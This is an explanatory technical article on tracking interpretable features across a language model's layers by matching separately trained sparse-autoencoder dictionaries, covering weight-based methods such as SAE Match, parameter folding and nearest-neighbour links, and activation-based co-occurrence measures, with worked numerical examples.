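# Tracking features across the layers of a language model by matching separate per-layer dictionaries

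## Why do features from different layers need to be matched?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model to break that activity into parts, called features, that a person can interpret. Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer. Each SAE has its own numbered list of features, often tens of thousands of them, and nothing in the training links one layer's list to the next. A feature that responds to the word "panic" in layer 2 may well have a counterpart in layer 3, but its number in layer 2 doesn't indicate its number in layer 3. Feature matching is the search for such counterparts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks do by examining the computations inside them, use it to follow one piece of information through a model's layers.

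### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps one long vector of numbers for each token position. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is cheap to study, the vector has 768 entries. It passes through a stack of layers, 12 in this case. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other token positions, and an MLP block, which processes each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the result of layer $\ell$ as

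$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the vector as it arrives from the layer before and $h'_\ell$ is the same vector after the attention update. Apply the formula repeatedly, and the vector at any depth turns out to be the token's starting vector plus everything that every block has added so far. This running sum is the residual stream. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling before each block that one can mostly absorb into the neighbouring weights.)

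The adding is what makes it plausible that a direction in this space keeps its meaning from layer to layer. Suppose the MLP block in layer 3 adds a multiple of some direction $d$ whenever the text mentions panic. A later block can pick this up by taking the dot product of the stream with $d$. If $u_4$ is the total update from layer 4, then after layer 4 that dot product is

$$d \cdot h_4 = d \cdot h_3 + d \cdot u_4 .$$

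In a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. So unless layer 4 writes along $d$ in particular, the last term is small and the signal passes through mostly intact. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) states this as a rule that information a layer adds to the stream persists until another layer actively deletes it.

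Layers do seem to delete information from the stream, which is to be expected because the stream is crowded. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so after 25 layers, a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads free up space by reading a direction and writing back its negative. A layer can also move information to a different direction. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) reports that feature directions in an 18-layer model drift substantially across layers, though they stay far more stable than chance would predict.

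A cruder measurement compares the whole vector before and after a layer. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) did this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Vectors from adjacent layers were fairly similar, and more so in larger models. This is encouraging for matching, but a high average similarity between whole vectors does not guarantee that any particular direction was preserved.

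### Sparse autoencoders and their latents

The autoencoder is needed because the 768 numbers are hard to interpret directly. The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. If we rotated the whole space and adjusted every weight matrix that touches it to compensate, the model would behave exactly as before. Models also appear to represent many more properties than they have dimensions, by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. This idea, called the superposition hypothesis, can work because only a few of the properties are present at any one token.

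If that picture is right, each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a large unknown set, and the job is to recover the set. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, were among the first to try this on language models with an autoencoder. In the notation of a later release, which Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe, the network has two steps:

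$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}} .$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction, and $f(x)$ is a list of non-negative numbers, much longer than $x$ and mostly zeros. Each position in that list is a latent. Latent $i$ has an encoder vector (row $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$), which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector (column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$), which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The full set of latents is the layer's dictionary.

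Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ while keeping few latents active. The standard measure of the second aim is L0, the average number of active latents per token. Designs differ mainly in the function $\sigma$ and in how they hold L0 down:

- The early recipe sets negative values to zero (a ReLU) and penalises the sum of the activations. A side effect is that latents come out too weak even when the thing they detect is plainly there.
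- TopK keeps the $K$ largest values at each token and zeroes the rest, which caps L0 directly.
- JumpReLU gives latent $i$ its own learned threshold $\theta_i$. A value above the threshold passes through unchanged and anything below becomes zero, so with a threshold of 0.5 an input of 0.3 gives 0 and an input of 2 gives 2.

The choice between TopK and JumpReLU affects comparisons of activations between layers. Under TopK, a latent can be set to zero because $K$ others are stronger at that token, whereas JumpReLU applies a threshold to each latent independently. Partly for this reason, He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, train with TopK and then switch to a JumpReLU threshold, set so that $K$ latents are active on average.

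Many earlier papers used "feature" both for the directions an SAE learns and for the concepts the model itself supposedly uses. Lieberum and colleagues call the learned directions "latents" to keep the two separate. A latent is stored as a row and a column of the SAE's weights. The claim that it represents a feature, meaning a real property of the input or of the computation, is a hypothesis, and sometimes a poor one. One layer's dictionary may have no latent for a feature that is present in the model, or may split the feature among several latents. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain an SAE on the same data from a different random start, often fewer than half of its latents reappear.

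### Why the numbering does not carry over

The order of a trained SAE's latents is arbitrary. Reordering the rows of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$, the biases and any thresholds, and then the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ in the same way, leaves the output and training loss exactly the same, because the reconstruction is a sum over latents and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. An SAE with 24,576 latents therefore has 24,576 factorial equivalent dictionaries, and which one training arrives at depends on the decoder's random initialization. Cunningham and colleagues call the ordering "(arbitrary)" when they list the first five entries of one dictionary.

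There is therefore no reason to expect latent 500 to represent the same feature in two SAEs trained separately on neighbouring layers, even if both have found the same features. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) paired latents by number across the layers of Gemma 2, an open Google model, and found that the paired weights differed widely, as expected.

*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of this for one feature in GPT-2 small. The correlation column shows how closely each latent's activations rise and fall with those of its counterpart one layer later, where 1 is perfect agreement.

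| Layer | Latent number | Correlation with next layer's counterpart | What it responds to, according to GPT-3.5 (shortened) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21891 | 0.97 | panic, anxiety |
| 1 | 19235 | 0.99 | strong fear, alarm |
| 2 | 20272 | 0.99 | "panic" as a word |
| 3 | 18762 | 0.99 | fear, distress |
| 4 | 17895 | 0.98 | urgency, crisis |
| 5 | 21017 | 0.96 | panic as a concept |

These six entries are almost certainly one feature, though that would be hard to tell from the descriptions alone. The activations barely change at layer 4, so the shift from panic to urgency in the last column more likely comes from GPT-3.5's choice of words than from a change in the feature. Balcells and colleagues used disagreements like this to find wrong descriptions.

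Features like this one, which have a very similar counterpart in the next layer's dictionary, are pass-through features. They take up dictionary entries without adding information, and they clutter any diagram of how a model computes something. Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which two features persist over five layers and combine partway through to form a third. Separate dictionaries need 13 latents to describe these three features, plus many arrows that mostly connect a feature to itself one layer later.

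The GPT-2 small dictionaries have too many latents to match by hand. They hold about 300,000 in total, which makes more than six billion possible pairs between adjacent layers.

### Matching afterwards or training jointly

Researchers can track a feature across layers by matching the latents of separate per-layer dictionaries after training, or they can train a single dictionary on many layers so that a persistent feature can have one entry from the start.

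Joint training comes in several forms, including crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on several layers at once. Each of its latents has one activation value but a separate decoder vector for every layer. A CLT is a set of sparse networks that imitate the model's MLP blocks. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

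Lawson and colleagues trained a multi-layer SAE that uses the same encoder and decoder vectors at every layer. They expected each latent to switch on at some layer and stay on, as it should if directions keep their meaning. Over a large sample of text, latents were indeed active at many layers, but for any single token a latent was often active at only one, and that layer varied from token to token. The result was much the same when they first passed each layer's vectors through a learned transformation meant to bring the layers into a common coordinate system, so drifting directions don't seem to explain it. The idea that a feature persists across layers along a fixed direction is therefore at best incomplete, and a matching method that relies on it will miss some matches.

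Lindsey and colleagues say that clustering the latents of separate SAEs could in theory achieve the same consolidation as a crosscoder, but they expect it to be hard in practice because of the randomness in SAE training. The main reason to match separate dictionaries is that they already exist and took a lot of computation to train. Gemma Scope alone took over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

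Researchers match features across layers to trace each feature's history. They want to know whether a feature continues one from the layer before or is new, perhaps assembled from several earlier ones. They also want to know how many layers it lasts, where it stops, and whether it still responds to the same inputs by the end (it might have narrowed to one context, for instance). Chaining the matches from layer to layer gives a feature-flow graph, with latents as nodes and matches as links, which researchers can use to try to answer these questions. But the graph tracks dictionary latents rather than the features themselves, so a chain that breaks at layer 7 may mean that the model has discarded the information, or only that the layer 7 dictionary has no latent for it.

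### The open dictionaries

Most matching studies rely on a few public collections with a dictionary for every layer. The oldest in regular use covers GPT-2 small. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, credits it to Joseph Bloom and dates it to February 2024. The collection's model card, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, describes how the dictionaries were trained. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, which cover larger models, followed later that year. Both also include dictionaries for attention and MLP outputs, but the residual-stream dictionaries matter most here.

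| Collection | Model | Layers | Latents per residual-stream dictionary | How it enforces sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 Small SAEs | GPT-2 small | 12 | about 25,000 | penalty on activations |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B | 26 | about 16,000 or 66,000 | JumpReLU |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B | 42 | about 16,000 or 131,000 | JumpReLU |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | about 33,000 or 131,000 | TopK, converted to JumpReLU |

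Gemma Scope also has wider dictionaries, up to about a million latents, but only at selected layers. At the widths in the table, every layer of a model has a dictionary of the same size, which is convenient for methods that pair latents one to one.

A successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), provides SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to the model card *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the release also contains crosscoders covering some of the layers of each base model, and CLTs for the two smallest models. Researchers can therefore try both matching separate SAEs and using jointly trained dictionaries on the same model, without training any dictionaries themselves.

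## How are features matched from dictionary weights alone?

The most direct way to match two dictionaries is to compare their decoder vectors. If a latent in layer 3 and a latent in layer 4 write in nearly the same direction, they probably represent the same feature, provided the model keeps the feature's direction fixed between the two layers. The comparison uses only the SAEs' weights, so there is no need to run the language model to collect activations. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) names two established ways of doing this across layers. Linear assignment gives every latent its own partner, while nearest cosine lets several latents share one.

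### SAE Match

Balagansky and colleagues presented the linear assignment method, SAE Match, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. It assumes that the dictionaries of layers A and B contain largely the same features in a different order, and it looks for the reordering that lines them up best. Write $d^A_i$ for the decoder vector of latent $i$ in layer A, and $\pi(i)$ for the number of its partner in layer B. In its basic form, SAE Match chooses the permutation $\pi$ that minimises the total squared distance between partners:

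$$\min_\pi \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert d^A_i - d^B_{\pi(i)} \rVert^2 .$$

Multiplying out a single term gives

$$\lVert d^A_i - d^B_{\pi(i)} \rVert^2 = \lVert d^A_i \rVert^2 + \lVert d^B_{\pi(i)} \rVert^2 - 2\, d^A_i \cdot d^B_{\pi(i)} .$$

Now sum over all latents. The first part comes to the same total for every pairing. So does the second, because a permutation uses each latent of layer B exactly once. Only the inner products depend on who is paired with whom, so minimising the squared distance is the same as maximising

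$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} d^A_i \cdot d^B_{\pi(i)} .$$

If the vectors have length 1, each inner product is a cosine similarity. Gemma Scope's decoder vectors have length 1 because Lieberum and colleagues rescaled them after each training step. For those dictionaries, the best permutation is the one with the highest average cosine similarity.

The matrix product $(W^A_{\mathrm{dec}})^\top W^B_{\mathrm{dec}}$ gives a table of all the inner products, with a row for each latent in layer A and a column for each latent in layer B. Matching the latents means picking $n$ entries, exactly one in every row and one in every column, with the largest possible sum. This is the linear assignment problem, and the Python library SciPy has a standard solver for it. There are too many possible assignments to try them all, but exact algorithms, the best known of which is the Hungarian algorithm, have running times that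 grow at worst with about the cube of $n$. For a dictionary of 16,384 latents, the table has 268 million entries, which an ordinary computer can hold in memory.

The solver maximises the total, so it will give one latent a worse partner whenever that helps the others by more.

### The origin in merging networks

Balagansky and colleagues took the idea from research on combining neural networks. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) wanted to interpolate between the weights of two separately trained networks and get a working network at every point. A network's hidden units, like an SAE's latents, have no fixed order, so directly averaging two networks mixes unrelated units. They therefore first reordered one network's units to line up with the other's, matching them either by their activations on data or by their weights. The two methods worked about equally well for merging,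 but weight matching was orders of magnitude faster.

Exact weight matching is NP-hard for a deep network, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. It is hard because reordering one layer's units also reorders the next layer's inputs, which makes the choices for different layers interact. Ainsworth and colleagues used an approximation that improves the matching one layer at a time. An SAE has only one hidden layer, so there is only one permutation to choose, and an assignment solver finds the exact optimum.

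The analogy is imperfect because Ainsworth and colleagues aligned networks that do the same job, whereas SAEs on neighbouring layers reconstruct different vectors, and the later layer may well contain features that the earlier one lacks. The solver still pairs every latent. Balagansky and colleagues treat a large squared distance between partners as a sign that no similar latent exists, but the scale of these distances differs for each pair of layers, so a cut-off chosen for one pair will not necessarily suit another.

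### Parameter folding

The directions of the decoder vectors leave out how strongly each latent tends to be active. In a JumpReLU dictionary, some of this information is in the thresholds, and parameter folding is a way of moving it into the weights. Let latent $i$ have encoder vector $w_i$, encoder bias $b_i$, decoder vector $d_i$ and threshold $\theta_i > 0$. Folding replaces them with

$$w'_i = \frac{w_i}{\theta_i}, \qquad b'_i = \frac{b_i}{\theta_i}, \qquad d'_i = \theta_i\, d_i, \qquad \theta'_i = 1 .$$

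The SAE's output stays exactly the same. Before folding, the latent computes $z_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$ and adds $z_i d_i$ to the reconstruction if $z_i$ exceeds $\theta_i$. After folding, it computes $z_i/\theta_i$, which exceeds 1 in exactly the same cases, and adds

$$\frac{z_i}{\theta_i} \cdot \theta_i\, d_i = z_i\, d_i .$$

For example, with a threshold of 4, an input of 6 adds $6d_i$. After folding, the same input becomes 1.5, which is above the new threshold of 1, and it adds $1.5 \times 4d_i = 6d_i$ as before. An input of 3 adds nothing before or after folding.

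A decoder vector of length 1 becomes a vector of length $\theta_i$, the size of the smallest contribution the latent can make when it is active.

Balagansky and colleagues introduced folding because the residual stream grows with depth. If a block adds an update $u$ to the stream $h$, then

$$\lVert h + u \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 + 2\, h \cdot u + \lVert u \rVert^2 ,$$

so the vector gets longer unless the update points largely against it. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) attributes the growth to updates that partly align with the stream, and reports that early in training the length can rise roughly in proportion to the number of layers. A feature that stays the same in every other respect may therefore make a larger contribution in layer 20 than in layer 10. Unfolded decoder vectors, all of length 1, contain no trace of this.

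Balagansky and colleagues observed that the average threshold in Gemma Scope rises with the length of the residual stream vectors. This is at least partly due to how Lieberum and colleagues prepared the files. The raw lengths vary by orders of magnitude, so they divided each layer's activation vectors by a constant $C$ before training to put all the layers on the same scale. After training, they multiplied the thresholds by $C$ so that the finished SAEs would accept raw vectors. Layers with longer vectors therefore get higher thresholds almost automatically.

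It is less clear that growth with depth should affect the matching. With folded decoder vectors, the quantity to maximise becomes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \theta^A_i\, \theta^B_{\pi(i)} \cos\!\left(d^A_i, d^B_{\pi(i)}\right).$$

When the match uses decoder vectors alone, a scale factor common to a whole layer has no effect. If every threshold in layer B doubles, the total for every possible permutation doubles too, so the best permutation stays the same. Folding can only change the result through differences between latents in the same layer. Pairs with high thresholds count for more, so the solver favors good matches for them over good matches for pairs with low thresholds. That may be sensible, since latents with high thresholds make larger contributions, but it is a different justification from the one about depth.

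Balagansky and colleagues support folding partly by showing that the folded match has a lower squared error than the unfolded one. But they measured both errors on folded weights, and the folded match minimises that error, so it could not have come out worse. Their comparison of the latents' written descriptions, where folding also did better, is more informative. However, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) later found in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* that folding made almost no difference to the search for a permutation unless the match included the encoder biases. This fits the algebra above. The biases are a plausible exception because Gemma Scope's released biases also carry the factor $C$, so without folding they can outweigh decoder vectors of length 1.

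### Encoder or decoder weights

SAE Match can compare encoder vectors, decoder vectors or both. To use both, one can lay a latent's encoder vector, encoder bias and decoder vector end to end as a single long vector and proceed as before, and this is in effect the version that Balagansky and colleagues ran in their main experiments. (The decoder bias plays no part, because it belongs to the whole layer and not to any latent.)

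Balagansky and colleagues also compared which weights to match on, using layers 19 and 20 of Gemma 2 and scoring each option by how often matched latents were active together. Decoder vectors alone did about as well as the full set of weights, while encoder vectors alone did poorly. They left the reasons for later work. The full set probably behaves like the decoder alone because folding divides the encoder weights by the threshold and multiplies the decoder weights by it. With thresholds well above 1, the decoder weights then account for most of the distance.

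The encoder's poor performance is harder to explain. An encoder vector has to detect its feature without responding to anything else in the stream, so it likely depends on what the other latents in the dictionary respond to. A decoder vector only has to point in the direction the feature contributes, which should make it easier to compare between dictionaries.

Encoder and decoder weights conflict less often than this might suggest. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched two SAEs trained on the same MLP block of a small model from different random starts, once by encoder and once by decoder. Where the two matchings disagreed, the similarity was usually low in both, so most of the latents they matched differently had no good counterpart in the other SAE.

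### Nearest-neighbour matching

Laptev and colleagues dropped the requirement that every latent have its own partner. Their method takes latent $i$ in layer A and links it to whichever latent in layer B has the most similar decoder vector:

$$j = \arg\max_k \; d^A_i \cdot d^B_k ,$$

where all the vectors have length 1. The table of inner products is the same one that SAE Match uses, but no solver is needed. Each row's largest entry gives the match, and no latent's match depends on any other's. Nothing prevents two latents from choosing the same partner, and the two dictionaries can have different sizes.

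The top-$k$ version keeps the $k$ largest entries in each row and discards any that aren't positive. A latent can share its partners with other latents, and with $k$ above 1 it can have several, which suits a feature that the next dictionary has split into more specific ones. Laptev and colleagues focused on $k = 1$.

The direction of the search matters, unlike with a permutation. Forward matching starts from a latent in the earlier layer and looks for its best match in the later layer, and backward matching does the reverse. Laptev and colleagues match backward to find features that are new or altered. A later latent whose best match in the earlier layer is poor may be new, and a forward search might never reach it.

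### A worked example

Three latents in each layer are enough to show how the methods differ. The table gives the cosine similarity for each pair, with the decoder vectors in brackets.

| | B1 (0.8, 0.6) | B2 (0, 1) | B3 (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| A2 (0, 1) | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| A3 (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.8 | −0.6 |

A2 and B2 are identical, and A3 is very close to B1. B3 has no counterpart in layer A.

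Of the six one-to-one matchings, the best pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B3 and A3 with B2, for a total similarity of 0.8 + 0 + 0.8 = 1.6. It splits the identical pair, A2 and B2, and matches A2 with a latent at right angles to it, because one of the A latents must be matched with B3 and A2 is the most similar to B3. Keeping A2 with B2 and A1 with B1 would leave A3 with B3, at a similarity of −0.6, and reduce the total to 1.2. Matching A1 with B3 would reduce it even further.

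Nearest-neighbour matching from A to B still pairs A2 with B2, but it pairs both A1 and A3 with B1 and leaves B3 unmatched. The shared match is correct if A1 and A3 merged into one feature in the model, but wrong for A1 if A1 vanished and only A3 continued as B1. The weights alone don't show which happened.

Matching backwards, from B to A, gives different links. B1 links to A3, and B2 and B3 both link to A2. B3's similarity to A2 is 0, but its other similarities are negative. A1 is now the latent left out. The link from B3 shows why nearest-neighbour matching needs a minimum similarity, since every row and column has a largest entry even when it contains no good match. With top-2 matching from A to B, A2 and A3 each link to both B1 and B2, and A1 still links only to B1 because its second-best similarity is 0.

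Folding can make one-to-one matching keep the identical pair together. Suppose A2 and B2 have thresholds of 2 and all the other latents have thresholds of 1. Folding then multiplies the similarity between A2 and B2 by four. Keeping the pair together gives a total of 0.8 + 4 − 0.6 = 4.2, while the previous best matching gives 0.8 + 0 + 1.6 = 2.4.

The example exaggerates the problem, because in two dimensions an unmatched latent easily ends up pointing away from the others. In 2,304 dimensions, the size of the residual stream in Gemma 2 2B, it would be nearly perpendicular to most of them. We can imitate this by moving B3 into a third dimension, where its similarity to every latent in layer A is 0. The best matching then keeps both good matches, A2 with B2 and A3 with B1, and pairs the leftover A1 with the leftover B3, for a total similarity of 1.96.

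Data from real dictionaries support this. When Paulo and Belrose compared the Hungarian algorithm with nearest-neighbour matching, the great majority of latents had the same similarity to their partner under both, which suggests that the algorithm mostly matched latents to their nearest neighbours. Their SAEs came from the same layer. The two methods might disagree somewhat more between neighbouring layers, where some features appear and disappear.

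Optimal transport is a compromise between the two methods. Each latent has a weight, which it can split among several partners as long as every latent on the other side receives exactly its own weight. Suvorikova and colleagues use optimal transport to compare SAEs from the same layer, and set each weight by the latent's average squared activation, which they have to measure on text. In the example, if B3 were rarely active, it would need only a little weight, and most of A2's could still go to B2. Without smoothing, equal weights would give the one-to-one matching again.

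### Chaining matches over many layers

To follow a feature over a longer stretch of the model, researchers compose the matches between adjacent layers. If latent $i$ in layer A matches latent $j$ in layer B, and $j$ matches latent $k$ in layer C, then the chain links $i$ to $k$:

$$\pi_{A \to C}(i) \approx \pi_{B \to C}\big(\pi_{A \to B}(i)\big).$$

A 26-layer model needs only 25 matchings, one for each pair of adjacent layers, because they can be chained to connect all 325 pairs of layers. Chaining is approximate, since matching layer A directly to layer C may give a different result. Balagansky and colleagues found that chains work adequately for nearby layers but diverge from direct matching as the layers get farther apart.

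Laptev and colleagues prefer chains because a feature can change so much over many layers that a direct comparison fails to match it. A chain of short steps can follow gradual change, but it can also drift too far from the original feature. If two links each have a cosine of 0.8 and turn in the same direction, the cosine between the two ends is only 0.28. The risk of a wrong link also grows with the length of the chain. If each link independently had a 90% chance of being right, all the links in a chain of ten would be right only about 35% of the time.

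The choice of method also limits which splits and mergers a chain can show, which affects any count of them. In a chain of permutations, paths never end, merge or split, so every latent in the first layer has a path to the last, however poor some of the links are. Forward nearest-neighbour matching with $k = 1$ allows two paths to merge, as A1 and A3 do in the example, but it can't show one latent splitting into two. Backward matching can show splits, because several later latents can share a predecessor, but each latent has only one predecessor, so a merger of two features appears as the continuation of one of them.

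### What weight matching assumes

Both methods compare vectors entry by entry, so the vectors must have the same number of entries. Even dictionaries from the same collection can fail this requirement. Gemma Scope's attention dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B take as input the outputs of the attention heads before their final linear transformation. These vectors have 2,048 entries, while those in the residual stream have 2,304, so Laptev and colleagues had to train their own attention dictionaries to include attention in the comparison. SAE Match also needs dictionaries with equal numbers of latents.

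The decoder vectors must also share a coordinate system. Two models trained from different random starts generally use different ones, so comparing their decoder vectors directly can fail even if the models have learned the same features. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) shows that a rotation learned from one batch of activations can largely correct for this. In Pythia-70m, a small open model, the corrected dictionaries reached an explained variance between 0.85 and 0.99 at every internal site. The layers of a single model already share coordinates through the residual stream, but a feature's direction can still drift between layers. If it drifts far enough, weight matching will treat it as one feature that vanished and another that appeared.

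Finally, the dictionaries must be comparable. Two layers may contain the same features, but if one SAE has twice as many active latents per token (L0) as the other, it will probably divide those features differently. Balagansky and colleagues used Gemma 2 dictionaries with an average L0 of 141 at layer 2, 59 at layer 3, 125 at layer 4, and between 68 and 83 from layer 5 to layer 24. They attribute their poor matches in the early layers to these jumps, and choosing SAEs with more even L0 values improved the results.

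Paulo and Belrose argue that the success of SAE Match on Gemma Scope also likely depends on the random seed, having learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same one. The shared seed didn't preserve the numbering of features across dictionaries, but it could still have led neighbouring dictionaries to represent similar features and to divide them about as finely. Matching dictionaries trained from different seeds would be a harder test of the method.

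Even when all of these conditions hold, a high cosine shows only that two latents write in similar directions, as Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*. The cosine does not measure whether the latents are active on the same tokens, or whether one affects the other. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that, even in SAEs that reconstruct their input perfectly, two latents can have identical decoder vectors and never be active together, or perpendicular decoder vectors and always be active together. These cases may be uncommon in practice, but we cannot tell how common they are from the weights alone.

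## How are features matched by when they are active?

Instead of comparing weights, one can run text through the model and record when each latent is active. Every layer processes the same token positions, so a latent in layer 3 and a latent in layer 4 each produce one number per token, and the two lists can be compared token by token. If both latents are active on "panic", "panicked" and "hysteria" and on little else, they probably represent the same feature. This comparison doesn't use the decoder vectors, so it is unaffected if the feature's direction drifts between the layers.

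Matching by activation also works for dictionaries from different models. In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) matched latents of Gemma 2 2B with latents of the larger Gemma 2 9B by the correlation between their activations. The two models' residual streams have different numbers of dimensions, so the cosine between their decoder vectors is undefined. But both models split text into the same tokens, so their latents' activations can be compared token by token.

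### Four measures of co-activation

Balcells and colleagues used four measures to compare each latent in GPT-2 small with every latent in the next layer. Write $x_t$ for the activation of the earlier (upstream) latent on token $t$, and $y_t$ for that of the later (downstream) latent. The first measure is the Pearson correlation,

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (x_t - \bar{x})(y_t - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (x_t - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (y_t - \bar{y})^2}},$$

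where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages over all tokens. It is 1 when the two activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and close to 0 for unrelated latents.

The other three measures only count tokens, so they need a rule for when a latent is active. A single cut-off for all latents won't work, because one latent may never reach a value that another exceeds almost all the time. Balcells and colleagues count a latent as active when its activation is at least 20% of its own maximum over a large sample of text. Let $n_u$ be the number of tokens on which the upstream latent is active, $n_d$ the number for the downstream latent, and $n_{ud}$ the number on which both are. Then

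$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{n_{ud}}{n_u + n_d - n_{ud}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{n_{ud}}{n_u}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{n_{ud}}{n_d}.$$

Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens on which both latents are active divided by the number on which at least one is. Sufficiency is how often the downstream latent is active when the upstream one is, and necessity is how often the upstream latent is active when the downstream one is. Despite their names, sufficiency and necessity are only frequencies, so a sufficiency of 1 does not show that the upstream latent causes the downstream one to be active.

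Suppose that in a text of 10,000 tokens, the upstream latent is active on 100 tokens, the downstream latent on 40, and both on 36. To keep the correlation simple, suppose also that each latent equals 1 when active and 0 otherwise.

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 36 / 100 | 0.36 |
| Necessity | 36 / 40 | 0.90 |
| Jaccard | 36 / (100 + 40 − 36) | 0.35 |
| Pearson | (10,000 × 36 − 100 × 40) / √(100 × 9,900 × 40 × 9,960) | 0.57 |

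When the downstream latent is active, the upstream one almost always is too, but the reverse is not true. We would expect this if the upstream latent responded to fear in general and the downstream one only to panic.

Pearson correlation also depends on how strong the activations are. If the upstream latent has the value 5 on the 36 shared tokens and 1 on its other 64, the correlation rises from 0.57 to 0.92. The other three scores stay the same, since 1 is exactly 20% of 5 and still counts as active. So a pair can have a high correlation and a low Jaccard score if both latents are active on the tokens with the strongest activations but only one is active on the tokens with weak activations.

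The Jaccard score adds no information beyond sufficiency and necessity, since $1/\text{Jaccard} = 1/\text{sufficiency} + 1/\text{necessity} - 1$, but it is hard to inflate. A downstream latent that is active on 60% of tokens will have a sufficiency of about 0.6 with any unrelated upstream latent. If that upstream latent is rarely active, their Jaccard score and correlation will both be close to 0.

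Splitting a feature lowers the symmetric scores even when nothing is lost. Suvorikova and colleagues analyse the case where one latent's activations are divided among several latents with no overlap. They use an uncentred correlation, which does not subtract the means and is nearly the same as Pearson's for rare latents. The correlation between the original latent and each successor is $\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the successor's share of the original's total squared activation. This result depends only on the activations, so it also holds between layers. With an even split into four, each successor scores 0.5 but its necessity is still 1, so necessity is the better measure for finding splits.

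Balcells and colleagues use a correlation of 0.95 as the cut-off for calling two latents equivalent. They chose it by checking random pairs with scores near a trial cut-off, judging from GPT-3.5's descriptions whether the two latents meant the same thing, and adjusting the cut-off accordingly. By the formula above, a successor needs about 90% of the original's squared activation to reach the cut-off. A feature that splits in half has no successor above it, so the feature would appear to vanish.

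These similarity measures work with any rule for choosing partners. Balcells and colleagues keep every link above a cut-off, so a latent can have several partners or none, and splits and mergers can appear in the graph. Son and colleagues tried nearest-neighbour matching and a one-to-one version, which repeatedly pairs the two unmatched latents with the highest correlation. The one-to-one version is simpler than solving the assignment problem exactly, but it can give a lower total correlation.

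Necessity and sufficiency can also relate one latent to several others. If two upstream latents each have a necessity of 0.99 for the same downstream latent, both are active on at least 98% of the tokens where the downstream latent is active. Balcells and colleagues treat such cases as approximate AND gates, and use high sufficiency in the same way to look for OR gates. However, high necessity is incomplete evidence for an AND gate, because both upstream latents could also be active on many tokens where the downstream latent is not.

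### The scale of the counting

Balcells and colleagues scored all 11 × 24,576², or about 6.6 billion, possible links between adjacent layers on 10 million tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. Across the 12 dictionaries, that makes about 3 trillion activations, far too many to store. Fortunately, Pearson correlation needs only five running totals for each pair,

$$\sum x_t, \quad \sum y_t, \quad \sum x_t^2, \quad \sum y_t^2, \quad \sum x_t y_t,$$

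and the other measures need only counts. They could therefore process 4,096 tokens at a time, update the totals and discard the activations. The finished scores still took up about 100 GB.

Even 10 million tokens is a small sample for latents that are rarely active. Between layers 4 and 5, 86% of pairs were active together on 10 tokens or fewer. Most of these pairs are unrelated and correctly score close to 0, but when both latents are very rare, a few shared tokens are enough for a high score. If each is active on three tokens in the whole sample and they share two, their Jaccard score is 0.5, which could be due entirely to one sentence that appears twice in the data. Among billions of pairs, some such coincidences are almost certain. Balcells and colleagues warn that correlations based on fewer than about 10 shared tokens may be spurious.

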